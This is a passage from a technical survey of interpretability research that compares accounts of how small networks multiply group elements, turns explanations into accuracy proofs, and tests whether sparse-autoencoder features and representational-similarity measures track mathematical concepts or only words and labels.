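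Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same type of network on *S*₅ and *S*₆ and came to a different conclusion. These networks have a single hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds a number that depends on *g* to a number that depends on *h*, then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with zero. Stander and colleagues found that these numbers were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. A coset is the set we get by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. In *S*₅, for example, the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, and the 24 that move the object in place 2 to place 1 form one of its cosets.

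One of their examples is a neuron that tests, in effect, whether *g* ⋆ *h* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation *h* acts first and moves that object to some place *j*. Then *g* moves whatever is in some place *i* to place 1, so the object from place 5 ends up there exactly when *i* = *j*. The neuron receives 6 − 2*i* from *g* and 2*j* − 6 from *h*, which add up to 2(*j* − *i*), so a positive total rules out the move from 5 to 1. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the permutation.

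Stander and colleagues checked how common the pattern was by comparing every neuron in 128 *S*₅ networks and 100 *S*₆ networks with every subgroup of the group. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these hardly varied within the cosets. In 126 of the 128 *S*₅ networks, removing the neurons without the pattern did not change accuracy.

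The coset account is consistent with Chughtai and colleagues' measurements, because a network that in effect counts the cosets shared by *g* ⋆ *h* and *z* also produces scores that correlate with traces. The disagreement was about the mechanism. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except with the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that neurons responded to both negative and positive totals. Accuracy remained perfect, and the prediction error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². The coset account predicts this result, since it only matters whether a neuron's total is zero, but they argued that the representation account does not.

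### The equivariance account

That experiment turned out to be weak evidence. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the identity alone and the whole group, so the networks cannot be using the coset method. Taking the absolute value still reduced the prediction error, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Stander and colleagues' other interventions also had effects in the same direction as before. If any of the interventions had failed, that could have counted against the coset account, but their success did little to support it over its rivals.

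Wu and colleagues then looked for structure that both accounts had missed. One irreducible representation of *S*₄ consists of the rotations and reflections that carry a tetrahedron onto itself, and each of them permutes the four corners. A set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute in this way is what they call a ρ-set. The standard representation of *S*₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron goes with an ordered pair of vectors *u* and *v* from the ρ-set, and all the neurons for that set share one further vector *w*. Together they give the answer *z* the score

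−Σ (*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*) × ReLU(*u* · ρ(*g*)*w* − *w* · ρ(*h*)*v*),

where the sum runs over all pairs and the dots multiply two vectors to give a number.

The matrices only reorder the ρ-set, so we can replace *u* by ρ(*g*)*u* and *v* by ρ(*h*)⁻¹*v* without changing the sum. The score becomes

−Σ (*u* · ρ(*g*⁻¹ ⋆ *z* ⋆ *h*⁻¹)*v*) × ReLU(*w* · (*u* − *v*)).

The score now depends on the inputs and the answer only through *g*⁻¹ ⋆ *z* ⋆ *h*⁻¹, which is the identity when *z* is the right answer. This property is called bi-equivariance. The wave scores have it too, because they depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so adding 1 to both *a* and *c* leaves them unchanged. In the second form of the sum, a pair with *u* = *v* contributes zero. For a wrong answer, the matrix can map some *v* to a different *u*, which makes the first factor large and lowers the score. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer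 always gets the highest score for certain representations, including the standard one of *S*₅.

On this account, both earlier descriptions of single neurons were correct. Wu and colleagues prove that the numbers a neuron receives from one input fit a ρ-set exactly when they are both built from one irreducible representation and constant on the cosets of a suitable subgroup. Neither condition is enough alone. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

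The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Across 50 networks trained from different random starts, the standard representation of *S*₅ appeared much more often than another four-dimensional representation. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other. Since the network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, the standard representation requires at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100, and these networks had only 128. According to Wu and colleagues, across all the representations, the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learned it. The counts were published before anyone proposed the ρ-set account, so they could not have been chosen to fit it.

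None of the three accounts implies that the networks have the general concept of a subgroup. The weights encode particular subgroups of one group, for use in one task. A mathematician who has the concept can apply it to a group they have never seen and prove theorems with it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

When two explanations fit the same observations, we need a way to measure how much of the network each one explains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning each explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy and using the proof's length to measure the explanation's quality. This is different from proof compression, which concerns proofs in mathematics.

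The proof uses a program that reads the network's weights and computes a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Together, the argument and a record of running the program on a particular network prove a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues approximate the proof's length by the amount of computation the program needs, and measure the bound's tightness by dividing it by the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats length as a measure of an explanation's simplicity and tightness as a measure of its accuracy.

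A program that always outputs zero is very short but proves nothing, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Neither requires an explanation of the network. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes a baseline between these extremes, in which checking half the inputs of a perfect network proves that its accuracy is at least 50 per cent. An explanation has to guarantee a higher accuracy than this baseline for the same amount of computation.

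Gross and colleagues first tried the method on a task that doesn't involve groups. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to. The first proof ran a network on all of the nearly 17 million inputs, which took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A second proof relied on the fact that the order of the numbers has almost no effect on the networks. It checked only sequences with at most three different numbers and used worst-case assumptions for the rest. This guaranteed 95.31 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. A third proof made fuller use of the explanation of how the networks work and needed only 2²¹ operations, but it guaranteed just 70.2 per cent.

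Wu and colleagues applied the method to the dispute about groups. Their program builds an idealised copy of the network that follows a given explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other, and how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If the margin is 5 and the differences in scores can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also answer correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the proportion of inputs that pass this test. A false explanation cannot raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy, because the program measures how far the real network departs from the explanation.

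Bi-equivariance makes the proof shorter. The idealised network treats all pairs of inputs alike, so the program can run the network on a single pair to work out how strongly it favours the right answer. For a group with *n* elements and a network with *m* neurons, checking every input takes time proportional to *mn*³, while the proof from ρ-sets takes time proportional to *mn*².

On 100 networks trained on *S*₅, checking all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed that essentially every answer was right. The proof from ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent accuracy on average, modestly better than the roughly 34 per cent that checking pairs one by one would guarantee in the same time. The bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks, including 45 for which it was at least 95 per cent, and zero for the other half.

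Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector *w* varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the pairs were missing. Either fault invalidates the substitution that makes the score bi-equivariant. The explanation failed for 45 per cent of the *S*₅ networks. The average bound for the rest was 91.7 per cent, partly as a result of selection, since the researchers identified the faults by studying networks with poor bounds. The explanation also failed for 48 per cent of networks trained on *S*₄ and 78 per cent of those trained on *A*₅, the even permutations in *S*₅.

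The proof from cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues regard a poor bound as only weak evidence against an explanation, although they regard a tight bound as strong evidence for one. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves many choices, and a bound can also fail because the program makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Every network they examined, including those they could not explain, had neurons that fitted both the coset and the representation descriptions, so a correct description of each neuron was not enough to explain how the network reached its answers.

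### Why the proofs are hard to scale

Checking every input soon becomes impractical, because each additional number multiplies the work by 64. Gross told Filan that it takes a minute or so to check a network that finds the largest of four numbers on all its inputs, but that doing the same for twenty numbers would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4. Any proof about a larger network would have to rest on an explanation of how it works, and the explanations so far come from detailed study of very small networks.

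Another difficulty is noise, the many small contributions in a network that seem to do nothing and nearly cancel on most inputs. A proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, unless it can rule that out with little computation. Slides for the work by Gross and colleagues, also titled *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), give an example in which several matrices are multiplied. The largest difference within a row of the product is about 1.8, but bounding it one matrix at a time gives about 97. The slides list the exponential growth of such errors with depth as an open problem.

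Some contributions are noise in one calculation but essential to another, so researchers cannot simply train the network to remove them. Gross also reports that non-linear steps, such as ReLU, are the hardest parts to compress. Wu and colleagues describe progress in one case. Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) found that the ReLU neurons in modular-addition networks approximate an integral, much as a sum of thin strips approximates an area, and used this to bound the networks' error in linear time. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs do something similar, but have not shown it.

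Nobody has an explanation of a language model as complete as the one for modular addition. Gross told Filan about a project that would instead start the proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. The proof would calculate the accuracy that the crosscoder's features imply, then bound how far the real network's accuracy could differ from it. The proof would be shorter than checking every input only if the features combined in simple ways, so that researchers could study each one separately and add up the results. If the features interact in more complicated ways, the bound will be poor, even if each feature has a convincing description.

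## Why matching by words and symbols misleads

The networks trained on group operations are given arbitrary symbols, so none of their features can be responding to the word "subgroup". A language model's training text often contains that word, as well as many passages that use subgroups without naming them. If one of the model's features is active on sentences about subgroups, it may be responding to the concept, the word, or other words that tend to appear nearby. Token-level alignment doesn't distinguish these causes, because it identifies a feature with a concept on the basis that both occur with the same words or symbols. People do the same with formal libraries when they assume that a definition named `Prime` means what they mean by "prime".

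### How names and concepts come apart

Mathematicians use the same adjective for different concepts. A normal subgroup is one whose left and right cosets agree, a normal vector is perpendicular to a surface, and a normal distribution is a bell curve. "Regular" can describe a polygon with equal sides and angles or a graph in which every vertex has the same number of edges. A feature that is active on every "normal" is tracking spelling. A feature that is active on only one sense is better evidence that the network represents the concept, though it may only be responding to a neighbouring word such as "vector".

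One concept can also have several names or definitions. "One-to-one" and "injective" functions are the same thing. A normal subgroup can be defined by its cosets, or as the set of elements that some structure-preserving map sends to the identity. These two definitions are equivalent but share almost no vocabulary. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates systems that translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. It has no answer key because a statement may also have several faithful Lean versions, and matching symbols against one version could mark the others wrong.

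Writers also use concepts without naming them. A proof may show that the permutations fixing the first object include the identity, and that combining or reversing them gives permutations that also fix that object. This establishes that they form a subgroup, but a search for the word "subgroup" would miss the proof.

In formal mathematics, a familiar symbol can also have an unfamiliar definition. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. Thus 2 − 3 = 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. Mathlib also has separate names for the two notions of prime that differ among the numbers *a* + *b*√−5. `Nat.Prime` is the one about factorisation, and `Prime` is the one about dividing products. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses a language model to judge Lean statements, giving it the Mathlib definitions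 and instructing it to interpret each term by its definition, "not by how its name sounds".

### Features chosen by ten words

The clearest tests of token-level alignment in activations concern reasoning in general rather than a particular mathematical concept, though many of the texts are solutions to mathematics problems. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report SAE features for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They began by comparing solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems. From the words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often, they chose ten that suggested uncertainty, exploration or reflection, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively".

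They then gave each of the SAE's 65,536 features the score

*p* × *H*^0.7 − *q*.

Here *p* is the feature's share of all feature activation in short windows around the ten words, and *q* is its share everywhere else. *H* ranges from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the words, to 1, for a feature that responds equally to all ten. They kept the 200 highest-scoring features, examined each by hand, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

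The main evidence that these features matter comes from steering, a causal intervention that adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Galichin and colleagues added each direction at twice the feature's highest observed strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point. Another 29 had no effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4. Galichin and colleagues report fuller results for seven features, the best of which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, all seven raised the score, four of them by one problem and the best by four problems.

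The abstract reports a 2.2 per cent gain in performance and 20.5 per cent longer reasoning, but these figures come from different features. The feature that produced the accuracy gain made solutions only about 5 per cent longer, and the one that produced the increase in length raised accuracy by 0.8 points. On AIME, the most successful feature made solutions slightly shorter. Choosing the best of several features on the same problems also tends to exaggerate the gain. The steering results suggest that some of these directions affect how the model solves problems, but they don't show whether the features represent reflection or the words that usually express it.

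### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026). For each model and layer, they took the 100 SAE features whose activations differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in the reasoning, then inserted three of them into 64-token pieces of web text. In other versions they inserted two- or three-token phrases. Three extra words do not turn web text into an argument, so a feature that represents reasoning should respond very little.

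They measured the response as the change in average activation divided by the typical spread of the activations, counting 0.2 as a weak effect and 0.8 as a strong one. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer, data and selection method across six models: two from the Gemma-3 family, two from the Gemma-2 family, Llama-3.1-8B, and the DeepSeek model that Galichin and colleagues had studied.

In the main experiments, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded at least weakly, and between 23 and 66 per cent responded strongly. Features in the Gemma-2 models, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, depended less on single words. Between 43 and 56 per cent of them responded, but at most 8 per cent did so strongly. For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' own SAE and selected 100 features on mathematics problems, of which 77 responded. Because they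 selected these features by a different method, the result does not show how many of the original 46 would respond.

A feature that responds to inserted words may still detect a concept, since a feature for subgroups ought to respond when someone mentions subgroups. We also need to know whether it responds to the concept when the usual words are missing, and whether it responds to those words when the concept is absent. Ma and colleagues tested both on features that had not responded to the insertions, taking up to 20 from each combination in the main experiments, 248 in all. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detected and to write two kinds of text. One kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and the other paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern.

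For example, one feature was active on a solution written as a first-person plan for taking 4 stickers from 7, but inactive on an impersonal paraphrase of it. The feature was also strongly active on a passage that used "I", "first", "next" and "thoroughly" to describe stocking a break room with coffee beans. Gemini found counterexamples of both kinds for the features it examined and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

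That zero partly reflects a strict standard. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature could fail even if it tracked reasoning well in ordinary text. Gemini also made the final classification. Some of the supposedly non-reasoning texts are debatable too. One gives step-by-step directions to a ruined temple, and some people would call such planning a form of reasoning. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning could be spread over many features. Even so, the coffee-bean example shows that a convincing description of a feature can be very different from what activates it.

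They suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours cue words. Suppose an activation has a component of size 3 along one direction for "wait". The reasoning content also has total size 3, but it is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.3 along each. If the dictionary consists of these 101 directions and λ = 1, the loss is smallest when each feature's strength is 0.5 below its true value, or zero if the true value is less than 0.5. The SAE therefore keeps "wait" at strength 2.5 and loses all of the content. This calculation assumes a fixed dictionary, but a real SAE learns its directions and might find a better one for content that recurs.

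Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of its features. None raised accuracy, and one reduced it from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This does not contradict Galichin and colleagues, who steered a different model. Ma and colleagues argue that even an increase in accuracy would not establish what a feature represents. Amplifying a feature for "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, and that word alone may lead the model to recheck its work.

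### Whether the solution is finished

A feature can also follow the form of a text. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues looked for features that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it read 2,000 solutions from reinforcement learning, a form of training that gives each attempt a numerical reward. Half the solutions had high rewards and half had low ones. A small set of features separated the two halves cleanly, with a score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 means tight, distant clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005.

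Nagilla and colleagues then trained a classifier on the text alone, using counts of words and phrases. Given one good and one bad solution it had not seen, it ranked the good one higher about 75 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only the solution's length, whether the reasoning section ended properly, and whether the final answer was boxed did so about 70 per cent of the time, with a wide margin of error. Final answers were boxed in 99 per cent of the good solutions and 69 per cent of the bad ones. An SAE trained in the ordinary way on general text did not separate good solutions from bad ones at all.

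The researchers conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. But removing the words that mark an answer barely changed the text classifier's performance, so it must have had other cues. The results are therefore stronger evidence that wording in general separates the groups than that completeness does. The study was small and used single training runs, but it shows why the raw-input control used for probes matters for SAEs too. If the researchers had looked only at the activations, they could easily have described the clusters as good and bad reasoning.

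### Steps instead of tokens

An ordinary SAE describes the activation at one token, but a step in an argument usually spans many tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, therefore train an SAE on whole steps. Its encoder converts the current step and all the text before it into a list of features, only a few of which are active. The decoder is trained to generate the current step from these features and the earlier text. Since the decoder already has the earlier text, the features need to represent only what the step adds.

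Yang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict properties of a step from the step-level features. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the error in predicting a step's length fell from about 26 tokens with the better of the ordinary SAEs to about 2 with the step-level features. Predictions of whether the step was correct improved from 74.4 to at most 80.6 per cent. On MATH-500, the ordinary SAE was slightly better at predicting correctness (86.9 against 86.2 per cent), but the step-level features were better at predicting whether a step followed logically from the previous ones (76.6 against 67.4 per cent).

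The largest improvements are in surface properties. We should expect this because the decoder is trained to reproduce the step's exact wording, so the features must carry information about its words. In another test, the researchers decoded a step's features after a different problem's text, and language models judged that almost nothing from the original context had leaked through. This supports the claim that the features isolate what is new in a step, but that includes both the step's mathematics and its phrasing. In one pair of examples, changing some features altered only the phrasing, while exchanging others changed the order of operations. Inserting cue words and paraphrasing steps, as Ma and colleagues did, would test how generally the features separate phrasing from mathematics.

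### Reading a statement through its definitions

Matching symbols is risky for formal statements too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three similar Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The first correctly requires the set to be non-empty. The second omits this condition and is false, since an empty set has no points. The third reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it says only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because the two points can be the same. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, an automatic translator changed the meaning of 19 per cent of the statements.

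In a large project, the important condition may be several definitions away from the theorem. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks a theorem by following those definitions. Its program, LeanTrace, collects every definition the statement mentions, then every definition those mention, and so on until it reaches Mathlib or Lean's core library. It leaves out proofs, which do not affect what the statement means. A language model then compares the collected definitions with the informal claim and classifies the theorem as "aligned", "misaligned" or "undetermined", quoting its evidence. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) similarly tells its reviewers to inspect the definitions that a comparison depends on, and allows them to answer "not decidable".

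Shen and colleagues applied the method to 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. One manuscript claims that there is a certain two-dimensional shape made by joining points, edges and triangles. The formal theorem reads only `theorem main : MainStatement`, which doesn't describe the shape. `MainStatement` requires a `FiniteComplex`, whose definition contains a number *n* and a collection of faces. The number counts the corners, though a reader might mistake it for the dimension. Another condition mentions triangles, but it restricts certain moves along the shape's edges and allows the shape to have higher-dimensional pieces. The formal theorem therefore doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional, so it proves less than the manuscript claims.

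OpenAI acknowledges this omission in its notes. Yet when Shen and colleagues gave the model Astra access to the whole project, it reported that the theorem matched the claim. LeanTrace had reduced the material from 4,550 declarations to 24. This is a single case, and Shen's team has not yet completed a controlled comparison with other review methods. They also took most of their informal claims from comments in the Lean files and had not checked those comments against the manuscripts. They treat the discrepancies they found as candidates for human review, so the study does not give an error rate.

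The same project uses Lean's unusual subtraction. It counts the edges along a path by subtracting 1 from the number of corners listed. For an empty list, Lean would give 0 instead of −1. This is harmless here because another definition excludes empty paths, but a reader has to find that definition to know. LeanTrace would not explain the subtraction, since it stops at the library and keeps only the names and types of library definitions. It also traces only what a statement is built from and leaves out which later results rely on that statement, the other part of a concept's functional role.

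### A test for a "subgroup" feature

For a feature in a language model, we can separate the word from the concept by writing texts for all four combinations. Suppose that a feature seems to represent "subgroup". Examples of the texts might be:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Word present** | The even numbers form a subgroup of *C*₁₀₀. | The drug helped one subgroup of patients. |
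| **Word absent** | The even numbers in *C*₁₀₀ include 0, and adding or negating them gives even numbers. | The odd numbers in *C*₁₀₀ include 1, and adding or doubling them gives even numbers. |

We would write many examples for each cell and average the feature's activation over them. If the averages are 8 and 7 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, the feature responds mainly to the word. If they are 8 and 1 in the top row and 7 and 0 in the bottom row, it responds mainly to the concept.

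A feature is harder to interpret if its activation averages 8 when both the word and the concept are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. It responds strongly to "subgroup" only when the word has its algebraic sense, and only weakly to the concept without the word. Comparing row and column averages would hide this, because the word and the concept each raise the activation by 4 on average. The same is true of a feature that responds to either one alone, with averages of 8 for both, 4 for either, and 0 for neither. Researchers therefore need to report all four cells. Ma and colleagues' two kinds of counterexample correspond to the cells in which only the word or only the concept is present.

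Replacing the word "subgroup" with a nonsense name gives a stricter test. A text might define a "dravel" of a group as a subset that contains the identity, the inverse of each member and the result of combining any two members. It would then say, "Let *D* be a dravel of *C*₁₀₀." A control text would omit the condition about combining members and end with the same sentence. The control definition also covers sets such as {0, 1, 99}, which is not a subgroup because 1 + 1 = 2 is missing. We then compare the feature's activation at the final "dravel" in each text. Since the final sentences are identical, a consistent difference must come from the definitions. A third text could keep the word "subgroup" but define it as any subset with exactly seven elements. If the feature stays fully active, it is responding to the familiar name.

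We also have to check that the model can apply the definition, since otherwise we learn little from an inactive feature. One way is to ask whether a dravel of *C*₁₀₀ can have seven elements. The answer is no under the first definition, because the size of a subgroup must divide 100, but yes under the control definition, as with 0, 1, 2, 3, 97, 98 and 99. The test should use several nonsense names, in case one resembles a word in the model's training data. None of the studies above included this test for a mathematical concept, so the activations given here are only illustrations.

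### When matching words is enough

A word match is enough for some purposes. Someone searching a model's training data for passages on Sylow subgroups can use a feature for "Sylow", because the name has few other uses and missing a passage does little harm. Word matching is also an easy way to find candidate features, as long as researchers then test them. Ma and colleagues recommend treating such correlations as hypotheses.

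Matching full names is exact within one version of a formal library. Lean, for example, resolves every use of `Nat.Prime` to the same definition, so two theorems that mention it use the same notion. Between libraries, or between a library and a textbook, we have to compare the definitions or the concepts' positions in their dependency graphs. To claim that a network has a concept, or that two networks share one, we need at least to test with texts that contain the word without the concept, or the concept without the word.

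## Comparing representations by their geometry

We can also compare two networks without using words, by looking at how each one arranges the same inputs. If both put 3 close to 4 and far from 9, they may represent numbers in the same way, even if they use different neurons. The inputs can also be proofs, as in maps made from a prover's activations. These methods compare the shapes that activations form, but they do not measure a concept's functional role in mathematics.

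### Four ways to compare activations

The simplest method compares distances. We record one activation per input in each network, then calculate the distance between every pair of activations within each network. Nine inputs give 36 distances per network, and we calculate the correlation between the two lists. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how psychologists and neuroscientists developed such comparisons. The two networks can have different numbers of neurons, and rotating all the activations of one network doesn't change the result. But Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that such methods don't establish whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

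Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score. Let *X* be a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron of the first network, and let *Y* be the same for the second. We subtract each column's average, so that every column adds up to zero, and calculate

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. The entries of *Y*ᵀ*X* measure how each neuron of one network varies with each neuron of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the numerator also compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables and runs from 0 to 1, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*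 (2025), which counts it among the most widely used measures. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could match up corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts.

A third approach is to fit a linear map that predicts each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons. The score is the proportion of the variation that the map explains. This is more lenient than CKA because the map can stretch some directions and shrink others, and it can be too lenient. Suppose we record activations for nine numbers in a model with 4,000 neurons per layer. Unless the nine activation vectors are linearly dependent, some linear map will send them to any nine points, including the right ones in the wrong order. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps can't distinguish representations that have at least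 as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

Finally, we can match individual SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares two SAEs by the cosine of the angle between their features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. This requires both SAEs to describe the same layer of the same network. For two different networks, we would have to compare how strongly the features respond to the same inputs.

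### The numbers from 1 to 9 in language models

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied several of these methods to four language models: BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. They put the numbers from 1 to 9, as digits or English words, into sentences for tasks such as counting objects, comparing two numbers, adding, multiplying, giving the next or previous number, and naming odd or prime numbers. They recorded the activation at the number, mostly from a layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

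In most tasks the numbers formed a similar arrangement, with activations becoming less alike as the difference between the numbers grew. To compare two arrangements, the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. This is good evidence that the models order the numbers similarly across tasks.

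Hu and colleagues found a magnitude direction in Qwen2.5-Math's activations by regression, and a parity direction by taking the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers. The two directions were 88.8 degrees apart, almost perpendicular. The direction that separated primes from composites was 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction. They conclude that the model encodes parity independently of magnitude, while primality is partly tied to magnitude.

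The choice of numbers explains at least some of this. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones. If the activations contain a component proportional to the number, it cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25 and the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so the component does not cancel, and the direction tilts towards magnitude even if the model encodes the two properties separately. The sentences are also a problem, because in one of them, "The set of odd numbers includes three", the activation at "three" may carry information about the earlier word "odd" rather than about the number. Comparing shapes does not remove this confusion between word and concept.

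Hu and colleagues tested whether a linear map could carry one task's activations onto another's. They first measured how far the tasks used the same directions. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20 per cent of the variation in another, but 36 to 42 per cent for the next-number and previous-number tasks. They then used SVCCA, a method that keeps the main directions for each task, finds the weighted sums of them that correlate most strongly between the two tasks, and averages the correlations. Most pairs of tasks scored between 0.80 and 0.90. Parity and primality scored lower, which the researchers take as a sign of additional structure that may not be linear.

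So the tasks occupy different directions, but linear maps relate them fairly well. The second finding is hard to judge because Hu and colleagues report a shuffled baseline for the mismatch but not for SVCCA. If a task supplies 45 activations (five sentences for each of nine numbers) and we keep 20 directions, shuffled data would have an average squared correlation of about 0.45. A correlation of 0.85 has a square of 0.72, which is higher, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if the baseline were zero.

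### The same function at different frequencies

Low scores can mislead too. Networks trained on modular addition reliably arrange the numbers in circles, a regularity that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. Suppose two networks add modulo 5 with the wave algorithm, one using frequency 1 and the other frequency 2. They place the numbers at these angles:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
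|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Frequency 2 | 0° | 144° | 288° | 72° | 216° |

Both arrangements support addition. The first gave 3 + 4 = 2 in the earlier example. In the second, we add 72 and 216 degrees to get 288, which is again the position of 2.

To calculate CKA, we give each number a row with the cosine and sine of its angle. The columns already add up to zero, because the five points are evenly spaced. One entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* is the sum, over *j* = 0 to 4, of

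cos(144°*j*) cos(72°*j*) = ½ cos(72°*j*) + ½ cos(216°*j*).

Both terms on the right run once through five evenly spaced points on the circle, so each adds up to zero. The other three entries of *Y*ᵀ*X* are zero for the same reason. *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* both have 2.5 in each diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, so the denominator is (2.5√2)² = 12.5 and CKA is 0/12.5 = 0. A fitted linear map also explains none of the variation, because no column of *X* correlates with any column of *Y* and the best map therefore sends everything to zero.

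The distances are even more misleading. Two points separated by an angle θ on a circle of radius 1 are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. In the first network, numbers that differ by 1 (counting 4 and 0 as neighbours) are separated by 72 degrees, a distance of 1.18, while the other five pairs are separated by 144 degrees, a distance of 1.90. In the second network, the two distances are swapped. Every distance in one network is 3.08 minus the corresponding distance in the other, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly −1.

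Yet the networks differ only in their labels. The second network places each number *n* where the first places 2*n* modulo 5. For example, it puts 3 at 72 degrees, where the first puts 1, because 2 × 3 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. This relabelling preserves addition, because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). Most relabellings do not, such as swapping only 1 and 2, which would turn the true statement 1 + 1 = 2 into 2 + 2 = 1, which is false modulo 5. If we compare *n* in the second network with 2*n* in the first, CKA and the correlation between distances both become 1.

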